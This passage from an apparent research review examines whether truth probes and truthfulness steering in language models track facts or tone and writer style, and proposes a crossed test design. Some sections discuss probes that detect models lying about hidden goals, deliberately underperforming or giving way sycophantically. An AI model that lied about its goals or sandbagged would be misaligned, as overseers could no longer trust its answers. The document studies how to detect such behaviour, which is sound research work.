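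In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked truth. The best method, which compared the activations for the two possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap between a probe that follows Bob's errors and one that follows the correct answers. When the training questions were easy and Bob's were hard, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79. In later layers, probes sometimes tracked the model's output instead, as in Jayabahu's game.

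Mallen and colleagues also varied the style and syntax of the questions for one model, Mistral 7B. With ten or more templates instead of one, the share of the gap recovered changed by at most 7 percentage points for four of the five methods that use labels. It fell from 87% to 71% for the fifth, and from 67% to about zero for contrast-consistent search, which doesn't use labels.

These results count against the idea that truth probes only detect who is speaking. But the models learned about Bob in a short final stage of training, on one narrow kind of error at a time. The persona hypothesis concerns unreliable writers in the original training data, and a model's representation of them may be more closely tied to its representation of facts.

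### Probes in persona coordinates

Some researchers use personas to make probes more general. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had models play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each role and found the three directions along which these averages varied most. Their probes used only an activation's position along those three directions.

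The idea is that a restricted probe can't learn a quirk of its training data if that quirk doesn't vary with the roles. On 10 datasets of deception and sycophancy, the restricted probes usually transferred better than probes trained on the full activations. Mahadik and Skapars tested only two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The advantage didn't hold in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Probes on the three persona directions had an average AUROC of 0.639 on datasets they weren't trained on, compared with 0.732 for probes on the full activations. A simpler score, the difference between the average deceptive and honest roles, reached 0.832. Adding ten roles about knowing or not knowing an answer raised this to 0.916, but the expanded version did worse than ordinary probes on a Qwen model.

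Al Zami and colleagues also tested lies in which a model denies knowing something it knows. A persona direction built from the new roles flagged 88% of these lies but also 95% of honest denials, so it was mainly detecting denial.

They then compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that used exactly the same words: "I do not know the answer." The three main persona directions had AUROCs of 0.712 to 0.721, no better than the best random directions, which reached 0.733. The random directions probably scored that high because the lies and honest replies answered different questions. A direction that separates questions the model can answer from questions nobody can answer scored 0.793. On a Mistral model, one persona direction did beat the random ones.

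A more complex probe did much better when the wording was held fixed. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained two models so that the same denial of a hidden goal was a lie from one and honest from the other. Their probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

### Role and instructions are better-established confounds than style

Compliance, likelihood and role can each make a probe favour false answers when prose style does not indicate which answer is true. Jayabahu's models answer with single letters, the likelihood test uses "Yes" and "No", and the compliance test uses numbers in brackets. Failing these tests is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects the style of unreliable writers.

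In the persona answers, by contrast, style often does correlate with truth. The assistant's answers tend to sound sober, while the conspiracy theorist's tend to use the language of conspiracy theories. Von Klinski and colleagues kept that wording when they put both answers after the character's prompt. A probe that mainly followed style should have kept a high score, so style can't easily explain why the "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

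But style may have helped the probes that did well, since a probe trained on examples with matched style can still use style. Von Klinski and colleagues' result of 0.976 doesn't rule this out, because they didn't rewrite the characters' answers in the assistant's voice.

The evidence that style confounds probes is weaker. Kumar's probes failed on pirate speech and other new styles, but this shows that they transfer poorly, not that they prefer reliable-sounding prose. Namjoo and colleagues' test with reversed wording cues came closer to showing such a preference, but its main cue was negation, which is partly a matter of content. When a probe fails during role-play, the cause is therefore more likely to be the role or the instructions than the way the character writes.

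## Does truthfulness steering change facts or tone?

Researchers can also test what a truth direction represents by steering a model along it and seeing how its answers change. The answers should get more facts right if the direction represents truth, but become more cautious or formal if it represents the style of careful writers. That change in style might raise the model's TruthfulQA score even if the model recalls no more facts.

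### How inference-time intervention works

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, introduced the best-known method of truthfulness steering. It acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. LLaMA-7B, the main model in their experiments, has 1,024 of them. The method has four steps:

1. Pair each TruthfulQA question with its true and false answers, run the resulting 5,918 pairs through the model, and record the output of every head at the last token.
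2. Train a separate linear probe on each head and rank the heads by accuracy on held-out pairs. Many heads do no better than chance, while the best is right 83.3% of the time. Keep the top 48.
3. For each of these heads, subtract the average output for false answers from the average for true ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction θ.
4. As the model writes, add α·σ·θ to the head's output at every token. Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength, usually 15 or 20.

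The table shows the effect of steering on TruthfulQA. The first column gives the share of written answers that were truthful. The second gives the share that were informative, calculated as the paper's combined score divided by its truthfulness score. The last gives accuracy on the original multiple-choice test. The LLaMA vectors came from 5% of the questions and the others from half of them.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Multiple choice |
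|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 97% → 89% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

Li and colleagues also compared several directions on LLaMA-7B, tuning the steering strength separately for each. The combined score for truthful and informative answers was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probes' weights, and 42.3% with the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark later found the same advantage for the difference of means when they steered a model's verdicts on plain statements.

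A difference-of-means vector that steers better than a logistic regression probe may also change tone more, because it can contain more style relative to truth. Suppose that one entry of an activation tracks truth and averages 2 higher for true answers than for false ones, with a variance of 0.25 within each group. Another entry tracks style and averages 1 higher for true answers, with a variance of 1 within each group. The difference of means is (2, 1). If the entries are independent and normally distributed, logistic regression divides each difference by its variance, which gives (8, 1). Relative to truth, the difference of means contains four times as much style as the probe does.

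### What TruthfulQA rewards

Steering may improve TruthfulQA scores only because it pushes a model towards cautious, formal or myth-correcting prose. The benchmark counts "I have no comment" as truthful and uses it as the reference answer to some questions, so the "true" examples that determine the steering vector include refusals. True answers also begin with a negation about four times as often as false ones, so the average difference between the two groups must include part of the model's representation of "No".

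Steering also needs few examples. The gain in truthfulness levelled off early as Li and colleagues added training questions, and a similar thing happened when Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on true answers. A model would learn a simple habit of contradicting the question just as quickly.

TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice test is also weak because many of its answers can be guessed without seeing the questions. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) presents an analysis by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja in which a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% this way. One of its rules discards answers that mean the same thing. If one option says that "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about smoking weed and another says marijuana, neither can be the only right answer. The other rule picks the odd one out. A working version of the tree scored about 67%, compared with 22% for random guessing.

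These tricks work only if a model sees all the options together. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that in the original procedure, researchers calculated the probability of each answer and chose the most probable one. Li and colleagues did the same, so the tricks can't explain their results.

Cues within a single answer are a bigger problem for steering. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the two negation features from their classifier, its AUROC fell from 0.715 to 0.592. They then discarded the answer pairs that most reinforced these cues. On the remaining 476 of the 790 pairs, the classifier did barely better than chance. Training on these pairs raised the Llama-3.2-3B probe's accuracy on the test with reversed wording from 26.7% to 45.0%, and four other classifiers also improved significantly. Training on a random subset of the same size did not improve the Llama probe.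 A steering vector made from the filtered pairs should also contain less of the negation cue, though Namjoo and colleagues tested only classifiers.

Three kinds of result can help distinguish a change in facts from a change in tone:

| Measurement | If steering improves facts | If steering changes only tone or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on neutral factual questions | Rises | Stays about the same |
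| Informativeness | Stays the same or rises | Falls if the model refuses more often |
| Questions with a surprising or informal true answer, such as "Do octopuses have three hearts?" | More true answers | More false denials |

### How much of the gain comes from refusals?

Li and colleagues found that stronger steering made LLaMA reply "I have no comment" more often. The share of such uninformative answers rose by about 8 percentage points for LLaMA, 2 for Alpaca and 9 for Vicuna. Even if each of these extra answers replaced a false one, they would account for only 45% of LLaMA's gain in truthfulness, 5% of Alpaca's and 28% of Vicuna's.

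The rest could still come from myth-correcting prose, because "No, that's a myth" counts as informative. The multiple-choice results give this idea some support, because steering changed what LLaMA wrote without much changing how it ranked TruthfulQA's own answers. When the researchers put example questions and answers from the benchmark in the prompt instead of steering the model, 49.5% of its written answers were truthful, almost the same as with steering. But the examples raised its multiple-choice accuracy to 32.5%, while steering left it at 25.9%.

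This comparison isn't decisive. The examples also showed LLaMA how true answers are worded in TruthfulQA, which could have helped with multiple choice. When the researchers used half of the questions and a higher strength, steering did raise multiple-choice accuracy, to 28.8%. They remark that steering doesn't drastically change the style of the answers, but smaller changes are still possible, such as more replies that begin with "No".

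Refusals can have a larger effect elsewhere. Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LITO*, generated answers at five steering strengths and trained a small network to choose the best one, or to reply "I have no comment" if none seemed right. They scored each system by

√(truthfulness × accuracy)

where truthfulness counts refusals as well as correct answers. Refusals alone can raise this score. If a model gets 10% of questions right and never refuses, it scores 10%. If it then refuses on another 30%, its truthfulness is 40% and its score doubles to 20%, with no more correct answers than before.

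Steering seems to have made GPT-2 large, a small model from 2019, refuse more questions without answering many more correctly. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' system raised the model's score on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, from 12.2 to 27.2. They attribute the gains on GPT-2 models to higher truthfulness with roughly constant accuracy. Since only correct answers and refusals count as truthful, the extra truthfulness must be mostly refusals. Refusing may be right when a model doesn't know the answer, but it doesn't show that steering uncovered hidden facts.

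Steering doesn't always make a model more cautious, though. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the 2023 method to newer models and had a language model judge truthfulness and informativeness separately. Steering lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's truthfulness from 76.1% to 57.5% and raised its informativeness slightly, from 22.7% to 25.8%. In one example, Qwen declined to name the villainous gremlin in the film *Gremlins* before steering and gave a wrong name afterward.

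Zhan and colleagues suspect that the method fails on Qwen because newer models share some computation between heads. When they instead chose heads using a nonlinear model of each head's activations, truthfulness rose to 80.6% and informativeness to 39.8%. More refusals can't explain a rise in both. Steering the heads they selected on TruthfulQA also improved scores on two other question-answering datasets, where only an exact match with the right answer counted. But these scores don't rule out a change in tone. One steered answer in their examples describes the forbidden fruit in the Bible as "often depicted as an apple but not specified in the text", which is more accurate and more carefully qualified than the original reply.

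### Does steering help with neutral facts?

Myth-correcting prose should help less on questions that don't involve a misconception. Li and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA vectors, unchanged, to three other datasets. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on the exam questions in MMLU. The model chose between fixed answers, so it could not have raised its accuracy by refusing to answer.

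These gains are the paper's best evidence that steering affects more than tone, but they are small. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so they may have been worded differently from the true ones. The researchers suggest that scores improved more on MMLU than on TriviaQA because MMLU's question format is closer to TruthfulQA's.

Later results on neutral questions are weaker still. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues made new vectors for each dataset and reported the best result from the five steering strengths, which favours steering. Llama2-Chat-13B's combined score rose only from 32.7 to 33.9 on Natural Questions and from 76.1 to 76.2 on TriviaQA. The 7-billion-parameter version did not answer some questions correctly at any strength, such as which flag is red with a gold star.

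Ying and colleagues ran a test in which tone could hardly matter. They used 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified and paired each correct answer with the answer to another question of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B along the truth directions from their earlier probing experiments and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

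Domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small. If the two answers had started equally likely, a domain-specific direction would have moved the correct one's share from 50% to about 51.2%, and the general direction would have moved it to 48.3%.

Steering also had close to zero effect on the roughly one in ten questions where the model did not already favour the correct answer. The effect was largest where the model was most confident, at about +0.10 for the domain-specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. The helpful directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely, not by making the correct one more likely. So steering mostly strengthened knowledge the model was already using.

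Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction does harm because it mixes factual truth with signals related to sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophantic lies did even more harm. Whatever the reason, a direction that classifies many kinds of truth well can still be a poor one for steering. This weakens the case for treating successful classification as evidence that the model uses the direction when it answers.

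None of these tests focused on surprising truths. The closest evidence comes from a vector that wasn't designed to increase truthfulness. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a vector for a skeptical persona made a Qwen model more inclined to disagree with users. The steered model answered both an opinion and a false claim with "I must respectfully disagree". Yet it gave the correct fact for all eight true claims and all eight false ones, the same as without steering. Steering also didn't change which fixed answer it chose on the opinion. This shows that steering can alter tone without altering facts, and that a push towards disagreement needn't make a model deny true claims, although 16 claims is a small test.

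### Recent work measures more than TruthfulQA scores

Some recent studies still rely on a small part of TruthfulQA. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports higher scores for truthful and informative answers on two models, with little change in general ability. But it used 81 questions, some to find the steering vector and the rest to test it. If it split them evenly, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

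*Steer2Edit* (2026) turns a steering vector into permanent changes to a model's weights. It tests whether the edited model gives a truthful answer a higher probability than a plausible false one, and checks performance on unrelated tasks. The method improved truthfulness more than three others did at a similar level of general performance. A model can't raise this truthfulness score by refusing to answer, but differences in wording between the paired answers could still raise it.

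Steering may also make a model more likely to state what it already believes, which is different from adding facts or changing tone. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested honesty vectors on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Llama-3.3-70B gave honest answers 53.6% of the time without steering and 75.5% to 81.2% of the time with it, depending on the method. Because MASK compares a model's answers with its own beliefs, a model can improve its score without recalling anything new.

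In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering Gemma-3 along the 2023 truthful direction made its answers more accurate, both before and after a user pushed back, but did little to stop it from abandoning correct answers when challenged. Steering along a separate sycophancy direction did the reverse. If the truthful direction mainly made the model contradict people, we would expect the model to keep its correct answers more often, so the result counts somewhat against the myth-correcting explanation.

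### Steering towards Shakespeare

The reverse experiment is to steer towards a style and see whether truthfulness changes. *StyliTruth* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat towards the style of Shakespeare in English and of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic novel, in Chinese, then tested it on TruthfulQA questions. When asked which birds can add as well as humans, the Shakespearean model answered that the parrot, the magpie and the canary had "a certain facility in these matters".

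The table compares the paper's own method, StyliTruth, with five existing methods. The style columns show how often a classifier recognised the target style, and the answer columns show how many replies were both truthful and informative.

| Method | Shakespeare: style | Shakespeare: answers | *Red Chamber*: style | *Red Chamber*: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Steer | 38.8% | 23.6% | 7.5% | 59.7% |
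| Vector prompt | 98.8% | 8.3% | 98.8% | 22.2% |
| CAA | 81.3% | 13.9% | 96.3% | 29.2% |
| Inference-time intervention | 98.8% | 19.4% | 97.5% | 9.7% |
| DRESS | 97.5% | 33.3% | 98.8% | 30.6% |
| StyliTruth | 97.5% | 38.9% | 91.3% | 50.0% |

The model scored 68.1% on the Chinese questions without steering, and every method that produced a strong style lowered that score a lot. An earlier draft, *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025), explains that the judge ignored style when it scored truthfulness, so the drop shouldn't just reflect a penalty for archaic prose.

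StyliTruth starts by finding the heads whose activations best distinguish styled from ordinary answers, and those that best distinguish true from false ones. Some heads are on both lists. In these, it finds the directions along which styled and ordinary answers differ most and removes them from the truth differences. If V is a matrix whose columns are these style directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, then a truth difference d becomes

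d − VVᵀd

The method then steers style and truth along separate directions and adjusts the strength at each token according to how far the activation is from its target.

On the Chinese questions, steering style and truthfulness without separating them gave 31.9% truthful and informative answers, compared with 50.0% for the full method, so the separation helps. But using the same strength at every token reduced the score further, to 20.2%, so much of the damage may come from pushing the activations too far, whatever the direction. Steering with random vectors of the same size would help check this. The evaluation also appears to have used only 72 questions, since every score in the two answer columns is a multiple of 1/72. If so, StyliTruth's lead over DRESS on Shakespeare was only four answers.

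Shen and colleagues also tried steering for style first and for truth in a second pass. The second pass raised the share of truthful and informative answers only from 33.1% to 34.7%, but it cut the overall style score from 0.123 to 0.016. These results could mean that the truth vector mainly changed tone, or the model may have gone back to ordinary prose because nothing was pushing it towards the novel's style any more.

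The researchers attribute the loss of truthfulness to an overlap between style and truth in the heads that are sensitive to both. The cosine between the style and truth directions was further from zero in these heads than in others (d = 0.64, p = 0.01). But they compared absolute values, which ignore whether a cosine is positive or negative. If the model associated Shakespearean prose with falsehood, the cosines should be mostly negative. A mix of positive and negative cosines could also have large absolute values without linking the style to either truth or falsehood.

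The overlap has other possible causes. The truth directions came from TruthfulQA answers, which differ in wording as well as truth, so some of the overlap may be between two styles rather than between style and truth. Steering towards a centuries-old style may also lead the model to adopt the beliefs of a character from that period. The experiment establishes that changing style can change which claims a model makes, but not that the model's truth direction is a direction for reliable-sounding prose. Shakespeare and *Dream of the Red Chamber* are also poor stand-ins for the style of people who spread misconceptions today.

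## How to design an experiment that separates truth from style

Most probing studies so far either reworded statements or set truth against something other than style, such as an instruction. Mishra and colleagues came closest to separating truth from style with medical questions in four registers, but an AUROC within one register can't show whether a probe scores a textbook falsehood above a colloquial truth. A crossed test makes that comparison directly, but it takes a few hundred facts and a lot of careful rewriting.

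### Building the test set

Start with facts the model knows, and write each one in every combination of truth and style. With one sober style and one breathless style, the location of Bhopal gives eight sentences:

| | Sober | Breathless |
|---|---|---|
| True | The city of Bhopal is in India. | omg you guys Bhopal is in INDIA!!! |
| False | The city of Bhopal is in Peru. | omg you guys Bhopal is in PERU!!! |
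| True, negated | The city of Bhopal is not in Peru. | omg you guys Bhopal is NOT in Peru!!! |
| False, negated | The city of Bhopal is not in India. | omg you guys Bhopal is NOT in India!!! |

Without the negated rows, a probe could do well just by detecting that "Bhopal" and "India" belong together. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose several hundred facts from at least eight topics.
2. Ask the model about each fact in an open question, several times, and keep the facts it always gets right.
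3. Rewrite every sentence in at least two styles that sound reliable, two that sound unreliable, and one that is merely unfamiliar, such as an inverted word order.
4. Have people check that each rewrite keeps the meaning.
5. Hold out whole topics, whole sentence templates and whole styles for the test.
6. Choose the layer and the cutoff on the training data, freeze the probe, and score every version of every held-out fact.

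For the second step, experimenters could copy the method in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). The paper used Claude 4.6 Opus to remove trivia questions with incorrect or non-unique answers, then kept only the questions that the tested model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and discarded the question if the assistant's answer disagreed with the facts.

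The unfamiliar style in the third step helps to explain a low score. If inverted sentences lower a probe's score as much as breathless ones do, the probe is probably responding to unfamiliar style rather than to signs of an unreliable writer.

The same rewriters should produce the true and false versions, because language models leave recognisable traces in what they write. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a classifier correctly identified which of seven models had written a text 98.7% of the time. If people wrote the true sentences and a model wrote the false ones, a probe could score well by detecting the author. Rewriting in a new style cut a word-based classifier's accuracy to 29.0%, so passing every sentence through the same rewriter should remove much of the evidence of who wrote it. Using several rewriters makes the results less dependent on the quirks of any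 one.

People need to check the rewrites because small changes in wording can alter a claim. "The octopus does not possess a single heart" could mean that it has several or that it has none. Checkers who don't know the purpose of the study should say whether two versions would be true in the same circumstances. They should also rate how plausible the claim sounds and how reliable the writer seems, since a "tabloid" style that readers trust can't stand in for unreliable writing.

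Holding out whole templates matters because a random split can put nearly identical prompts in both the training and test sets. Jayabahu acknowledges that the main secret-bit experiments have this problem. In a separate check, a probe trained on two templates for computing the bit scored 0.93 to 0.98 in the later layers when tested on two other templates. Holding out styles matters for a similar reason. Kumar's probes, for example, failed on pirate speech.

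### What the scores reveal

Suppose that a probe gives a sentence the score

1.0·T + 1.5·S + noise

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, S is 1 for reliable-sounding prose and 0 for unreliable-sounding prose, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. When two groups of sentences have average scores that differ by D, the AUROC is Φ(D/√2), by the same argument as for deception cues.

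In ordinary data, true claims sound reliable and false ones don't. The mixed probe's scores average 2.5 for true claims and 0 for false ones, so its AUROC is Φ(2.5/√2) = 0.96, which looks excellent. The table compares it with a pure truth probe, which scores 2.5·T plus noise, and a pure style probe, which scores 2.5·S plus noise.

| Comparison (the first group should score higher) | Mixed probe | Pure truth probe | Pure style probe |
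|---|---|---|---|
| True and reliable-sounding vs false and unreliable-sounding | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| True vs false, both in the same style | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| True and unreliable-sounding vs false and reliable-sounding | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| All true vs all false, every combination equally common | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The third row shows that the mixed probe relies partly on style. Its scores there average 1.0 for true claims and 1.5 for false ones, so it ranks false claims above true ones more often than not. The other rows are easier to misread, because a probe that ignores style but detects truth only weakly, with a score of 1.0·T plus noise, also gets 0.76 within a single style. Unlike the mixed probe, this weak probe still gets 0.76 in the third row.

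Accuracy at a fixed cutoff shows a similar pattern. With the cutoff at 1.25, halfway between the averages in ordinary data, the mixed probe classifies 89% of true, reliable-sounding claims as true but only 40% of true, unreliable-sounding ones. It also classifies 60% of false, reliable-sounding claims as true.

The first and third rows are enough to recover the weights. Converting 0.96 and 0.36 back into differences gives about 2.5 and −0.5. The truth weight plus the style weight equals 2.5, and the truth weight minus the style weight equals −0.5, so the truth weight is about 1.0 and the style weight is about 1.5. This assumes that style adds the same amount to true and false claims. If a model has trouble reading slang, true and false claims will separate less well in slang than in sober prose, so researchers should report the second row separately for each style.

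With 100 independent claims in each group, an AUROC of 0.36 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a hundred facts would be enough to detect this reversal. Detecting a smaller style effect would take more facts. The eight versions of a fact aren't independent, so errors should be estimated by resampling whole facts rather than individual sentences.

Multiplying a reversed probe's scores by −1 isn't a reliable fix. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* took probes trained on role-play and tested them on cases where models deliberately underperform. All five AUROCs were below 0.5, and reversing the scores raised them to between about 0.73 and 0.84. But choosing the right sign requires labelled examples from the new dataset. In the crossed test, no single sign works, because reversing the mixed probe would raise one AUROC from 0.36 to 0.64 but lower another from 0.96 to 0.04.

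### Controls

A good score on the crossed test could still have an uninteresting cause. Each of these controls rules out a different one.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A classifier that uses only stylistic features | Truth can be predicted from length, hedging, negation or punctuation |
| A classifier that uses only the words | Truth can be predicted from the choice of words |
| Probes trained on shuffled labels | The probe could fit almost any labels, or style alone could produce its score |
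| Erasing style directions and retesting | The probe depends on style |
| One frozen probe across all conditions | Scores differ because of retraining |
| Equal training sizes | A gain comes from more data instead of more varied data |
| Steering with truth and style vectors | The truth direction has no effect on answers, or changes only their tone |

Classifiers that see only stylistic features or only words should score about 0.5 on held-out facts. If they score higher, the sentences need revision. The word classifier has to be simple, such as one based on counts of words and phrases. A large pretrained model could use facts it learned in training, such as where Bhopal is, so its success wouldn't show that the wording reveals which sentences are true.

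Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the idea of training a probe on meaningless labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored about the same on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random one, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence of what the activations contain.

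This control is less useful for truth probes tested on new facts, because a probe can't have memorised a random label for a fact it has never seen. It also can't distinguish truth from style. A probe that detects only style still detects a real feature of the text, so it would beat the control as easily as a truth probe would.

Shuffling the truth labels within each style gives a more informative control than shuffling them across the whole dataset. Suppose that 90% of the true claims in a dataset are written in a sober style, compared with 10% of the false ones, and the rest are breathless. A probe that detected only style, and did so perfectly, would have an AUROC of 0.90. If researchers shuffle the labels among the sober sentences, and separately among the breathless ones, the labels still correlate with style but no longer track truth within each style. A control probe trained and tested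 on these labels can reach about 0.90, so a probe that scores 0.96 on the real labels beats it by only 0.06. Shuffling across both styles would lower the control to 0.50, and the same probe would beat it by 0.46.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this type. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The real probes outperformed probes given labels shuffled among activations from the same position, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

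Erasing style is a more direct test. If erasure removes only the style term from the mixed probe, the probe scores 0.76 on every comparison between true and false claims. That is a fall from 0.96 on ordinary data and a rise from 0.36 where truth and style conflict. A pure truth probe wouldn't change, and a pure style probe would score at chance. A fall on ordinary data alone is therefore ambiguous, but a rise in the conflicting cases shows that style was the cause.

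The style direction has to come from data in which truth and style are independent. In ordinary data the labels "sober" and "true" nearly coincide, so erasing the style direction would also erase much of the truth direction. Even with independent labels, erasure can remove part of the truth direction if the two directions overlap. If the cosine between them is 0.6, erasing style leaves 80% of the truth direction's length.

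Style probably occupies many directions, such as one for slang and another for exclamation marks. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction can't show whether information is necessary. Researchers should keep erasing style directions until a new style probe does no better than chance, and then train a new truth probe on what remains.

Retrained probes can differ even when the model's activations contain the same information, so Jayabahu recommends reporting a frozen probe beside them. Neither is always the better measure. A frozen probe could read the secret bit when the prompt stated it, but scored as low as 0.282 when one model had to compute the bit. Probes retrained on the computed bit reached 1.000.

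When one probe has more varied training data than another, it's easy to overlook differences in the amount of data. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe on models with hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Cooney and colleagues trained theirs on answers about which country a city is in, and didn't report how many answers they used. The probes also read different tokens. If one does better, the cause could be the amount of data, its variety or the choice of token. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would train one probe on 2,000 sober sentences and another on the same total, with 500 sentences in each of four styles.

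In the steering control, researchers add a truth vector and a style vector in separate runs and measure both accuracy and style each time. If the model represents truth and style separately, the truth vector should change only accuracy and the style vector only style. The truth vector must come from sentences matched for style, unlike the TruthfulQA answers that Shen and colleagues used.

Researchers should use equal numbers of questions whose correct answer is "yes" and "no", and report the results for each separately. When Jayabahu steered one Gemma model along a direction that read the secret bit perfectly, the share of truthful answers to rivals varied between 37% and 52% if the bit was 1, but stayed at zero if the bit was 0. A vector that only pushed the model towards answering "1" could produce the same pattern. The ally-trained direction, which misread the bit on rival trials, had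 a much larger effect on the answers.

### Training models on a known link

A crossed test shows how a probe behaves, but not why. The model might have learned from its training text that sober writers are more often right, or the probe might have picked up style from its own training set, as in the toy case. Researchers can separate these explanations by training small models from scratch on text where they control how style correlates with accuracy.

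Take a few thousand invented people, each with a birthplace, a profession and so on, and generate short documents about them. Half of the documents are in sober prose and half are in slang. Three versions of the corpus differ only in which style is more accurate:

| Link between sober style and accuracy | Sober claims that are right | Slangy claims that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% | 60% |
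| Zero | 75% | 75% |
| Reversed | 60% | 90% |

All three corpora have the same facts, the same amount of each style and the same overall accuracy. Knowing the style of a claim reduces a model's uncertainty about whether it is right by 0.09 bits on average in the positive and reversed corpora, and by nothing in the zero corpus. Style is as useful and as easy to detect in the reversed corpus as in the positive one, so a difference in results between the two must come from the direction of the link between style and accuracy.

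After training, researchers fit a truth probe to sentences in a third, neutral style and compare its scores for sober and slangy versions of the same claims. The probe's training data contain no style difference, so if it scores one version higher, the model must have linked that style with truth. Researchers can also train a second probe on sentences where true claims are sober and false ones are slangy. If that probe scores sober versions higher even in models trained on the reversed corpus, the difference comes from the probe's training data.

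Several experiments have already controlled the reliability of sources, as Joshi and colleagues did with their arithmetic agents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tagged definitions with random strings, and the model's preference for definitions with the reliable string grew as that string marked correct definitions more consistently. *Taken out of context* (2023) trained models on conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots, attributed to named news sources. The training data also included examples that matched one source more often than the other, and the models learned to give the more reliable source's answers. A style experiment would replace these names and strings with ways of writing.

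The arrangement of the errors matters too. Ravfogel and colleagues found that their small transformers formed a truth direction even when 99.9% of the training pairs were correct, but not when all of them were. The errors in their data also came in pairs, so the truth of the first claim helped predict the second. Each corpus should therefore come in two forms, one with errors scattered at random within each style and one with errors clustered in particular documents. In the scattered form, an earlier claim gives no information about the next beyond what the style gives, so representing truth would do little to improve the model's predictions. In the clustered form of the zero corpus, representing truth would improve them, but connecting truth with style would not.

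Ravfogel and colleagues also separated true from false natural-language sentences almost perfectly in transformers of two to nine layers, though they trained on one type of fact at a time. This suggests that the experiment can be run on small models. Some effects may only appear in larger ones, however. The effect Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied first became noticeable in a model with 1 billion parameters, perhaps because the task required knowledge of famous people that smaller models lacked. Using a training corpus that includes every fact the task requires would avoid that problem.

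### What each view predicts

A probe that tracks the writer's reliability is harder to distinguish from a truth probe than a style probe is, because it responds to both style and content. Among the writers from the persona hypothesis, reliable ones get 90% of their claims right and 80% of them write formally, while unreliable ones get 30% right and 40% of them write formally. If the two groups are equally common, the author of a true informal sentence has a 50% chance of being reliable, compared with 22% for the author of a false formal sentence. A reliability probe would therefore rank the true sentence above the false one and pass the hardest comparison in the crossed test.

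A style probe would give different scores to the same claim written in different styles, while a truth probe would not. The table lists this prediction and others.

| Test | Probe tracks truth | Probe tracks the writer's reliability | Probe tracks surface style |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim in sober and slangy prose | Same score | Sober prose scores higher | Sober prose scores higher |
| True slangy claim vs false sober claim | True one scores higher | Depends on which clue is stronger | False one scores higher |
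| One claim in both styles, after training on the reversed corpus | Same score | Slangy prose scores higher | Follows the probe's own training data |
| Same text under another source's name | Same score | Score changes | Same score |
| An error by a normally reliable source | Low score | Score stays high | Score stays high |

The last row may be the most useful test. Suppose a document's first ten claims are all correct. Each correct claim triples the odds that the writer is reliable, so the odds reach 59,049 to 1. A false claim then divides the odds by seven, to about 8,400 to 1. The writer still looks almost certainly reliable, so a reliability probe's score should hardly change, while a truth probe should give the false claim a low score. The long record is necessary because after only one correct claim, a false claim would lower the chance that the writer is reliable from 75% to 30%,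 and the scores from both probes would fall.

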